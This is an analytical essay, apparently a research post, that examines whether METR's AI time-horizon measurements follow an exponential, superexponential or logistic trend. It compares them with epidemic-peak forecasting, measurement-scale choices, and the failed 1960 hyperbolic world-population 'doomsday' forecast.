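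Chance can easily produce a difference of several points in such a score, because the total includes a contribution from every result and those contributions vary randomly. Moss therefore treats the four shapes as tied, even though a difference of 6 points, taken at face value, corresponds to odds of about 400 to 1.

The test is also a weak check on the trend over release dates. When Moss's method leaves out one GPT-5 result, the many that remain determine the estimate of GPT-5's ability almost completely, and the trend adds little. Curves that give different future values, and even somewhat different past values, would get similar scores, so the tie is weaker evidence than it seems that the shapes describe progress over time equally well.

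Other published scores test estimates of individual horizons, not the trend. METR leaves out one family of similar tasks for one AI, fits that AI's success curve to its other results, and predicts the missing ones. The version that predicted best used the same slope for every AI. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the advantage of a shared slope, which beat METR's standard method on eleven of twelve measures of accuracy.

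A score can favour the exponential even when the data follow a superexponential. Suppose twelve evenly spaced models follow the superexponential with five doublings, with independent errors of up to a factor of two either way in 95% of cases. Adding a quadratic term to the exponential would improve −2·ln L by 1.6 on average, less than AIC's penalty of 2 for an extra parameter. AIC would choose the exponential about 73% of the time. That choice is sensible for predicting more data from the same 29 months, but it misses a singularity less than four years later.

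Scoring forecasts of later models comes closer to what forecasters need to know, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves did this for six months at a time. But six months after the fifth doubling, the curves in the example are only a factor of 1.36 apart, and the gap takes about 11 months to reach a factor of two. Some fits are tested even less. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), for instance, fits its S-curve to all of a small dataset and holds back no data for testing.

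### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with better data, since they have daily counts and know roughly how infections spread. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that information was enough to predict the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave.

Their model adds lockdown to the standard description of an epidemic, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. The number of people that each case infects starts at R₀ and falls towards

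R₀ · p / (p + q)

If this number ends up below 1, cases peak and then decline. If it stays above 1, cases keep growing exponentially, but at a slower rate, until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends downward in both cases, so a slowdown does not show that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to official counts of active cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. The model fitted the past data well, but its 95% interval for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It put the chance that the measures in force would lead to a peak at 26%.

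The peak came around 18 April. This does not mean the forecast was wrong. Events with a 26% chance often happen, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have helped.

A small change in p was enough to reverse the outcome. The middle estimates were 0.007 per day for p and 0.062 for q, which implies that each case would eventually infect about two others. With p at 0.003, each case would have infected about 0.9 others, and the epidemic would have declined. Four weeks of data were not enough to estimate p that precisely.

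Better records would not have solved the problem. The study's preprint, *Predictability*, used data generated by the model itself, with no gaps or errors, for an epidemic that lockdown slowed but did not stop. A fit to the growth phase still left a wide range of possible outcomes, with a 3% chance that lockdown would succeed. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

Studies of other outbreaks found that the ceiling became clear only after growth had begun to slow. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a flexible S-curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. The second wave reached its turning point on 24 May. Its estimated maximum number of cases was 223 with data to 25 May and 271 with data to 29 May, then settled near 249 in June. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited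 situation* found the same for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the final size settled once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

An epidemic has a ceiling because the population is finite. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI time horizons, so an S-curve fitted to their early growth has less to support it.

### Tests for acceleration

Some researchers have tried to detect acceleration without choosing a complete curve. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) looks for a "jolt", its term for a positive third derivative of capability. The first derivative is the speed of improvement, the second is the acceleration, and the third is the rate at which the acceleration changes.

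However, growth can have a positive third derivative without being superexponential. An ordinary exponential, C = e^(r·t), has a third derivative of r³·e^(r·t), which is positive whenever r is. A logistic curve also has a positive third derivative until it reaches 21% of its ceiling. Orban acknowledges that a jolt is not enough to make doubling times shrink.

*Jolting Technologies* also defines a ratio that separates the curves better:

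(C‴ · C) / (C′ · C″)

Multiply a quantity by its third derivative, then divide by the product of its first and second derivatives, and the result is 1 for every exponential and 3 for the simplest hyperbola. Comparing this ratio with 1 would be more informative than checking whether the third derivative is above zero, but noise makes either test difficult. To estimate a third derivative from four equally spaced measurements, we weight them by −1, 3, −3 and 1 and add them. If the errors are independent, the combined error is about 4.5 times as large as the error in one measurement.

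Orban built a detector that smooths the data, then checks the size, pattern and duration of possible jolts. In simulations it found 95% of true jolts at low noise, 92% at medium noise and 85% at high noise, with false alarm rates of 5%, 8% and 15%. At the high-noise rate, a researcher who checked ten independent benchmarks with no jolts would have an 80% chance of at least one false alarm.

All of these results come from simulated data. Orban did not run the detector on a real series of AI results and says the hypothesis still needs empirical testing. The paper therefore shows that the detector can recognize the kinds of acceleration built into the simulations, but provides no evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

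For time horizons, a simpler test is to fit a quadratic to ln h, the logarithm of the time horizon, as Moss did, and check whether c, the coefficient of t², is above zero. The standard error of c is roughly proportional to σ / (L²·√n), where σ is the typical error in ln h, L is the length of the period and n is the number of models. In the example with twelve models and five doublings, the standard error is 1.3 times as large as c, so the test would usually fail to detect that c is above zero.

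### Which data would help soonest

Because L is squared in that formula, extending the series helps much more than adding models within the same period. A common threshold for detection is an estimate of c that is twice its standard error. To reach it within the original 29 months, forecasters would need about 110 models. If new models kept appearing at the same pace, four more over the next ten months would be enough. Forecasters could also reach the threshold without waiting if they cut the error on each horizon from a factor of two to a factor of 1.3.

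Reducing measurement error matters most for the newest models, where the curves are starting to separate. As of March 2026, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and it considered the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Adding more long tasks, each with several successful human timings, would reduce both problems. Testing the same AIs on the old tasks and the new, harder ones would show whether forecasters can join the two series without creating a bend in the curve.

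If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those people would finish sooner. The recorded lengths of the hardest tasks would then be too short, and the measured horizons of the strongest AIs would grow too slowly. ErnestScribbler could not test how this would affect the doubling time but has asked METR for the data needed to do so, which may not require new experiments.

If the measurements improve, data from late 2027 could begin to distinguish Moss's linear and quadratic shapes. The quadratic reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027 on average, when the linear shape would be at about a fifth of a month. That fivefold gap would be detectable even if measurements were off by a factor of two, although both forecasts have error margins of most of a year in either direction.

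A logistic curve is harder to rule out, because its ceiling can always be higher. If forecasters could reliably detect a 25% shortfall from the exponential, a 27-hour horizon still on trend would exclude ceilings below about 108 hours. It would not exclude a ceiling of 1,000 hours, which would have lowered that horizon by less than 3%.

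## How the unit of measurement changes the shape

Whether AI progress is exponential depends on the unit of measurement, so even perfect data would not settle the question. Suppose a quantity x rises by the same amount every year. Then e^x grows exponentially, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) follows a logistic curve, and 1 / (c − x) is hyperbolic, going to infinity as x approaches c. Up to that point, x and these three transformations of it rank the years in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between years. Any rising series can be given any of these shapes by changing its scale.

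### Four models on three scales

METR's formula for a model's chance of success makes it easy to convert between the usual scales. If the slope β is set to 1 for simplicity, the odds of success are h/L, where h is the model's time horizon and L is the length of the task. The logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, is ln h − ln L. The table applies this to the measured horizons of four models, with the last horizon taken from METR's newer task set.

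| Model | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on four-hour tasks | Log-odds on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 0.06% | 0.01% | −7.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 13% | 3% | −1.9 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 minutes | 65% | 31% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 92% | 75% | 2.5 |

In the 17 months between GPT-4 and o3, success on one-hour tasks rose by about 3.1 percentage points a month. In the next 10 months it rose by 2.8 points a month, so progress seems to have slowed slightly. But on four-hour tasks, the same models' monthly gain increased from 1.6 points to 4.4. Between the same two periods, the monthly gain in log-odds increased by about a quarter, and the monthly gain in minutes of horizon increased tenfold.

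If the horizon grows exponentially, the log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length rise linearly, so the success rate follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The inflection point comes when the horizon equals the task length. A benchmark score can therefore level off near 100% while the horizon keeps growing exponentially.

The values in the log-odds column are also ability scores. Kwa and colleagues explain in an appendix that the logarithm of the horizon has the same role in their formula as ability has in item response theory, so exponential growth in the horizon is linear growth in ability.

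*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares the horizons with the raw share of METR's tasks that each model solves. The share rises by about 6 percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. This is because the tasks are spread fairly evenly across about 17 doublings in length, from one second to 30 hours, so each doubling brings roughly another seventeenth of them within reach. If METR had included more long tasks, the same models' scores would have curved upward.

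### Equal steps on the scale

To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

The spacing between ability scores comes from an assumption about how ability relates to benchmark scores. Epoch AI's capabilities index, for example, uses a logistic curve to convert benchmark scores into ability. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would make the second rise only about 1.7 times as large as the first, and Lewis notes that such a line fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve.

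Time horizons have a natural unit and a true zero, but treating minutes as units of capability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so on this scale the step between two successive versions was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Every exponential has this property, since each doubling adds as much as everything that came before it.

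Lewis suggests that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a more able person may need a constant fraction of the time a less able one needs. In a small test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix problems in METR's code. The staff already knew the code, and few people would call them 18 times as capable. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what most people mean by ability, and an exponential trend in horizons represents steady improvement in ability.

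Minutes may still be the better unit for some questions, such as how much paid work AI could take over, because employers pay for labour by the hour. But Lewis thinks the link between horizons and economic value is loose too.

The choice of scale does not affect when an AI will first reach a one-month horizon, but it does affect forecasts of that date, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. A forecaster who picks a scale and extends a straight line on it is therefore choosing a functional form.

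### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes people. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, using two statistical models.

The first replaces the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible rising curve, the same for every AI. The second also gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from the curve because of effects shared with a family of similar tasks or specific to that task. It also allows for correlation between repeated attempts. All of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

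Both models predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, within the flat range of 2 to 30 minutes. For the strongest AIs, all the methods gave nearly the same success curves.

The second model also gives each AI an ability score, which is not converted to minutes. After a simple rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the second model's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a measure of ability labeled in minutes than to a measure of true time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the chart shows exponential growth.

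Lewis points to another irregularity in METR's tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps that take seconds, and most of the others are longer projects from a different collection. A project needs many steps to go right, so a small gain in reliability on each step produces a larger gain on the whole project. If an AI's success on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success on a chain of ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore have looked like an acceleration in 2024, when the leading models moved from the single-step tasks to the projects. Lewis calls similar evidence from Epoch AI's index far from conclusive. The change in task type also cannot easily explain why doubling times kept falling after 2024.

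Nobody knows how human time converts into difficulty for tasks longer than about a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight-line relationship to continue. If each doubling of task length adds less difficulty for longer tasks than for shorter ones, steady gains in ability will produce superexponential growth in the horizon. If each doubling adds more, growth will slow.

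### The infinite-horizon argument

Kwa and colleagues argue that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI that can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least, say, 50%. No task that people can do would be too long for such an AI, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential is finite at every date, so the trend would have to become superexponential and reach infinity by the time the AI arrived.

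The argument amounts to saying that difficulty has an upper limit, however long the task. Suppose that the difficulty of a task of length L is D·L / (L + c), which approaches D as tasks get longer. An AI of ability θ has an even chance on tasks whose difficulty equals θ, so its horizon is

h = c·θ / (D − θ)

If ability θ rises by the same amount every year, the horizon h grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity when θ reaches D. Steady growth in ability therefore produces a finite-time singularity in the horizon.

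In a January note, METR calls this a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but the argument assumes that AGI will arrive. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that this "somewhat begs the question", since an exponential trend could equally be evidence that superintelligence is out of reach on the current path.

Even if AGI is certain, the argument doesn't establish a date. Multiplying any exponential by S / (S − t), where t is the number of years from now, produces a curve with a singularity S years away. After one year, this curve is only 4% above the exponential if the singularity is 24 years away, and 33% above if it is four years away. METR's measurement error is at least a factor of two, so one new measurement could not distinguish either curve from the exponential.

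For the same reason, the argument is of little use for determining the curve's shape today. The trend could stay exponential for years and bend only at the end. The four curves compared in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fit the existing data about equally well, so those data do not show that the bend has started. The argument also gives no reason to expect finite milestones sooner. Someone who thinks a one-month horizon is enough to transform the economy can ignore how the horizon grows from there to infinity.

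A forecaster who wants a date has to assume how quickly growth will speed up. One co-author, commenting on METR's announcement of the paper, said a reason for not publishing a superexponential forecast was that the data could not show whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches infinity in three years at 10% and in a year and a half at 20%. According to METR, the equivalent assumption in the AI Futures timelines model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

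### Whether human-level AI needs an infinite horizon

The argument also depends on AGI succeeding at least half the time on tasks of every length, which METR's human participants did not do. Their success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so an AI that exactly matched them would have a 50% horizon of that length.

Chance errors may keep the time horizon finite even for a very capable AI. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes hard tasks from deep ones, such as building a video game with many levels, which have so many steps that chance errors become likely. Greater intelligence may solve the hard tasks without removing every chance error from the deep ones.

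Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes such errors with a simple formula. If an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, then

P(success) = 2^(−L/h)

The horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that this curve fits the AI results roughly as well as METR's does, with one parameter instead of two, although he judged the fit only by eye.

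In this model, o3's horizon of 110 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of 0.63% per minute, and Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to about 0.1% per minute. Exponential growth in the horizon means the failure rate halves at regular intervals. The horizon becomes infinite only if the failure rate reaches zero.

An AI that corrects its own mistakes could escape this limit. If its success rate levelled off above 50% as tasks got longer, its horizon would be infinite even though it still failed often. People may show a similar effect. Their success rate was still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would have reduced it to about 6%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the slower decline could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

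METR measures a task's length by timing only successful human attempts, which causes a further problem for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which had defeated other mathematicians for more than three centuries. An AI that failed at most problems of that kind would have a finite time horizon but might still be better than any mathematician.

### A horizon relative to people

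*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure: the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human participants. It fits a success curve to the human results and one to each AI's, in the form

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂ L

with L in minutes. Here a reflects success on one-minute tasks and b is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's curve crosses the human one at the length H, where

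log₂ H = (a − a_human) / (b − b_human)

For the human participants, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39. For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is 0.58. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, but it is more reliable than the participants up to about four and a half hours.

The human-relative horizon grows much faster than METR's measure over the same period, and a hyperbola fits it better than an exponential. The weights below, calculated from AIC scores, show how strongly the data support each curve.

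| | METR's 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| One-month horizon, if growth is exponential | November 2030 | December 2026 |
| Weight on the exponential | 55% | 1% |
| Weight on the hyperbola | 45% | 99% |

Much of the difference in doubling times is arithmetic. The logarithm of the 50% horizon is a/b, so for an AI like GPT-5, an increase in a is divided by 0.58. For the human-relative horizon, the same increase is divided by 0.58 − 0.39, or 0.19, so it has about three times the effect on the logarithm. Progress that doubles METR's measure every 6.8 months would double the human-relative one about every 2.2 months, even if b never changed.

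The case for a hyperbola is that b has been falling. When an AI's b reaches the human value, the denominator is zero and H becomes infinite, if the AI is also better on short tasks. This is easier to reach than an infinite 50% horizon, because the AI only has to beat people, whose own success declines on longer tasks. The hyperbolic fit put the date when H becomes infinite at 2 September 2026.

Claude Opus 4.5, whose METR results came out after most of the analysis was complete, nearly reached that point early. Its b was 0.40, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The post warns against taking this number literally. Halving the gap between the model's b and the human b squares the horizon, so when the two are this close, a tiny error in either curve changes the result enormously.

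The human data are also weak. METR thinks its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. The fitted human curve gives them a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would have managed 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon drops from 840,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The projected date for catching up moves much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people would have managed 80%. Extending the noisy trend in b directly gives around 2029.

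A more basic objection is that the differences in b between AIs may be mostly noise. METR found that its predictions were most accurate when it gave every AI the same b. If AIs do share the same b, the gap between it and the human value would never close, and steady gains in a would make the human-relative horizon grow exponentially, with no singularity. An AI can also get a lower b by failing more short tasks, which flattens its fitted curve. Opus 4.5 had a slightly lower a than earlier models, and one commenter suspected that poor results on some short tasks explained its long horizon.

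The 99% weight on the hyperbola is also fragile. It was calculated without GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results were unreliable, and the post acknowledges that the weights are sensitive to which models are included.

### Modelling choices that bend the trend

METR's choices of method can also change the shape, because they affect recent horizons more than old ones. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalized steep success curves and so made every curve slightly too flat. The mistake lowered the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raised those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep.

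Strong AIs fail few of the tasks, so estimates of their time horizon (the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%) depend more on the assumed curve than estimates for weaker AIs do. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and those of older models fell by less.

METR also tried to remove the effect of errors in the human timings. It added random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, or to 5 hours and 20 minutes using only the tasks METR has kept private. Estimates for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. METR considers these corrections very uncertain because adding errors of the same size as the existing ones sometimes had no effect and sometimes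 more than doubled the horizon.

Corrections of this size are enough to remove an acceleration. The doubling time from o3's 110 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is less than four months. It rises to nearly five months with the corrected horizon and to more than six months with private tasks only, which is close to the long-run rate.

The curve's shape also depends on the required success rate. METR's alternative success curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons but raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The same change of method can therefore make recent progress look slower at the 50% success rate and faster at 80%.

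## Hyperbolic growth and curves that reach infinity

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as a power of the quantity itself. With B for that power, called p above, the change in y per year is

dy/dt = k·y^(1+B)

If B is zero, the curve is exponential. If B is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as y gets larger.

### Solving the equation

Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting value y₀ at time zero gives

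y₀^(−B) − y^(−B) = B·k·t

For positive B, the term y^(−B) shrinks towards zero as y grows, so the left side can never exceed y₀^(−B). The right side keeps rising at a steady rate and reaches that limit at a finite time T:

T = 1 / (B·g₀)

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start, k·y₀^B. The full solution is

y = y₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/B)

Any positive B therefore gives a finite-time singularity, however small B is. Halving B only doubles the wait.

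Suppose a quantity starts growing at 5% a year and B is 0.5. Then T is 1 / (0.5 × 0.05), or 40 years. The quantity is four times its starting value after 20 years, 16 times after 30, 100 times after 36 and 1,600 times after 39. Its growth rate is 10% in year 20 and 50% in year 36. An exponential that stayed at 5% would have grown only sevenfold by year 39.

The singularity date depends heavily on B, which is hard to estimate from early data. Every curve in this table starts at 1 and grows at 5% a year at first:

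| B | Value after 9 years | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 1.57 | never |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 40 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 10 |

After nine years, the first three curves are within about 6% of one another.

### The 1960 population forecast

The best-known hyperbolic forecast appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

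N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In most species, crowding slows growth. The three argued that people might be an exception, because they communicate and cooperate, and a larger group could be better at keeping its members alive. The fitted exponent corresponds to a B of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The formula typically differed from their population estimates by about 7%.

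The fitted date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. The paper named Friday, November 13. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with population estimates that the economist Brad DeLong gave in DeLong (1998), plus the World Bank's count for 2023.

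| Year | Estimated population | 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 16 million |
| 1 | 170 million | 95 million |
| 1000 | 265 million | 190 million |
| 1500 | 425 million | 360 million |
| 1750 | 720 million | 680 million |
| 1900 | 1.8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 1998 | 6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 2023 | 8.06 billion | 54 billion |

For decades after 1960, world population exceeded the formula's predictions. Umpleby titled a 1987 note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993.

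The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.1% a year in 1962, and then fell steadily, according to *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* (Golosovsky, 2010). The formula implied a growth rate of only 1.5% in 1962 but required that rate to keep rising. Because population had been growing faster than the formula implied, the total stayed above the curve for some 30 years after the growth rate began to fall. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well.

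A year before the singularity, the formula gives 179 billion people. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population in mid-November 2026 at about 8.3 billion.

Population stopped following the curve because people began having fewer children. Death rates fell first, which sped up growth, and then birth rates fell too. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), published in the year when the formula reached infinity, reports that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run.

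Von Foerster meant the date tongue-in-cheek and expected some form of self-regulation to stop the curve, according to Rocha, who discussed the paper with him (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). Von Foerster's paper called for cutting the average family to just above two children.

### Refitting the population curve

Newer data support a hyperbola only for a limited period. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted the reciprocal of population, 1/N, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. When B is 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity, so any departure is easy to see. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and that line would reach zero in 2030, but the data bend away from it after 2000.

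A slower curve fits the data from before 1700 better, and its singularity is in the year 3130. But according to the 1960 paper, Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have predicted the date to within 110 years. The date looks that stable only if the forecaster already knows that a simple hyperbola is the right curve.

A related test works for any B. On a hyperbola, the reciprocal of the growth rate also falls along a straight line:

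1/g = B·(T − t)

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, applied this test to 206 population values. They found that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2026 describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, but the pattern has reversed over the past six decades. They also warned that a hyperbola fitted far from its singularity can match the data closely even when its parameters have large errors.

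Even after the break, the forecast depends on the choice of curve. Yakovenko replaced T − t in the hyperbola with √((T − t)² + τ²), which can't reach zero, and estimated τ at 32 years. The resulting curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had made a similar change to the yearly increase in population instead of the total, and so predicted a plateau. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase should then have peaked around 2030, but it began to fall decades earlier.

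Yakovenko's own forecast also looks doubtful. The curve after 2030 mirrors the curve before it because the formula is symmetric, not because of a finding about birth rates. The figure of 8.3 billion for November 2026 is already slightly above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko's World Bank data are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper only sketched a reason for growth to rise with population. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model of the feedback between population and technology. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) describes this feedback as more people producing more ideas and better technology supporting more people.

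The first part relies on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, the growth rate of technology A is proportional to population N:

(1/A)·dA/dt = c·N

The second part comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Technology limits how many people can live at a given income, and whenever income rises, population grows until the gain is gone. In the simplest version, population is proportional to technology, so both grow at the same rate:

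(1/N)·dN/dt = c·N

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

Kremer found support for the prediction in long-run population data and compared societies that had no technological contact with each other. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and faster population growth. The comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to a single history of the world.

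The relationship is loose, however. DeLong's figures imply that population grew by about 0.12% a year in the thousand years before year 1, but by only 0.04% a year in the thousand years after it, when there were more people. Roodman's model of world output allows for such slowdowns by adding random shocks to the hyperbola.

The fall in birth rates broke the second link. Technology kept improving, but richer people no longer had more children. Golosovsky suggests that before the 1960s most of the world's output above subsistence eventually went into population growth, and that afterwards more of it went into living standards.

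The first link, in which a larger population produces more ideas, could still hold when birth rates fall. But if population stops growing, the growth rate of technology in Kremer's model stays constant at c·N, so technology grows exponentially and has no singularity. Alexander (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

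In Golosovsky's analysis, the growth rate of the world's economic surplus peaked at about 4% a year, when there were about 3 billion people, and then declined. Population growth peaked at the same point. In the simplest model of the feedback, both would have kept rising.

### A few exponential eras

The same history may be a series of exponentials rather than a hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output over two million years as a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate is steady within each era and rises when a new way of producing things takes over.

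Hanson used a formula that lets a new mode either replace the old one or depend on it. In the later version (October 2000), farming replaced hunting, but industry worked alongside farming, so the industrial revolution was a smoother transition. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before.

Both readings are hard to rule out from the data. A simple hyperbola equals a sum of infinitely many exponentials, one for each growth rate, so a few well-chosen exponentials can approximate it over a long period. Hanson's version needs more parameters, since each era adds at least a growth rate and a starting point.

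Population history contains some evidence for separate eras of growth and some for a hyperbola. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues found long stretches of nearly exponential growth in early population, and a 4.5-fold rise in the growth rate after about 5500 BCE. Yakovenko's two curves meet in 1693, where the yearly increase quadruples. Both findings favour separate eras. But the growth rate then kept rising until the 1960s, as it would on a hyperbola, rather than staying constant as it would on a single exponential.

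The two readings lead to different forecasts. If growth is hyperbolic, it should speed up whenever the quantity gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a specific date. If growth comes in separate eras, it can stay at its present rate for a long time and then jump to a much higher one. The jump can't be predicted from the past growth rate, so this reading fits the slowdown since the 1960s more easily.

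Hanson concluded that the pattern weakly suggests another mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days instead of years. The estimate relies on only two earlier transitions. Like the hyperbolic forecast, it allows extremely fast growth this century, but a new exponential mode would not reach infinity.

### A hyperbola fitted to METR's time horizons

After METR published GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, one forecaster fitted a hyperbola to the series:

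h = C / (T − t)^q

The exponent q is 1/B, so the curve accelerates more gently when q is larger. With q set to 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and the hyperbola's error fell further as q rose. However, METR had found that hyperbolic curves fitted poorly.

The choice of exponent explains only part of this. METR wanted at most two parameters, so it had to fix the hyperbola's exponent, q, and the simplest choice is 1. The forecaster tried larger values, and the curve matched the latest models better with q at 2 or 3. But the hyperbola already had the smaller reported error with q at 1, the value that seems to do worst on METR's data.

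The newer data are not the main reason either. METR's original fit ended with o3, in April 2025, and the hyperbolic fit added GPT-5. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached about 160 minutes by GPT-5's release. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes. One model slightly below that path is weak evidence, particularly because o3 was above the long-run trend, but it doesn't support hyperbolic growth.

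Most of the discrepancy came from measuring errors on different scales. METR fitted its curves to the logarithm of the horizon. The forecaster fitted the exponential that way too, but fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves, where the newest models almost entirely determine the fit. The comparison then scored both curves by their errors on the horizons themselves, which favoured the hyperbola.

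Another analyst noticed the mismatch and fitted both curves the same way. On the original scale, the exponential's squared error was 25–50% lower than the hyperbola's with q = 2. On the logarithmic scale, the hyperbola fitted far worse. The forecaster accepted the correction and withdrew the claim that the data favoured a hyperbola.

The fits also gave dates, which are now possible to check:

| q | B | One-month horizon | Infinite horizon |
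|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| 3 | 0.33 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 4 | 0.25 | October 2026 | May 2027 |
| 5 | 0.2 | December 2026 | December 2027 |

With q at 3, the horizon reaches infinity on 15 November 2026, coincidentally two days after von Foerster's date. But the longest horizon METR reported for public models that month was 27 hours, about a sixth of a working month. The first four forecasts have therefore failed, and the fifth would hold only if the horizon grew sixfold within weeks.

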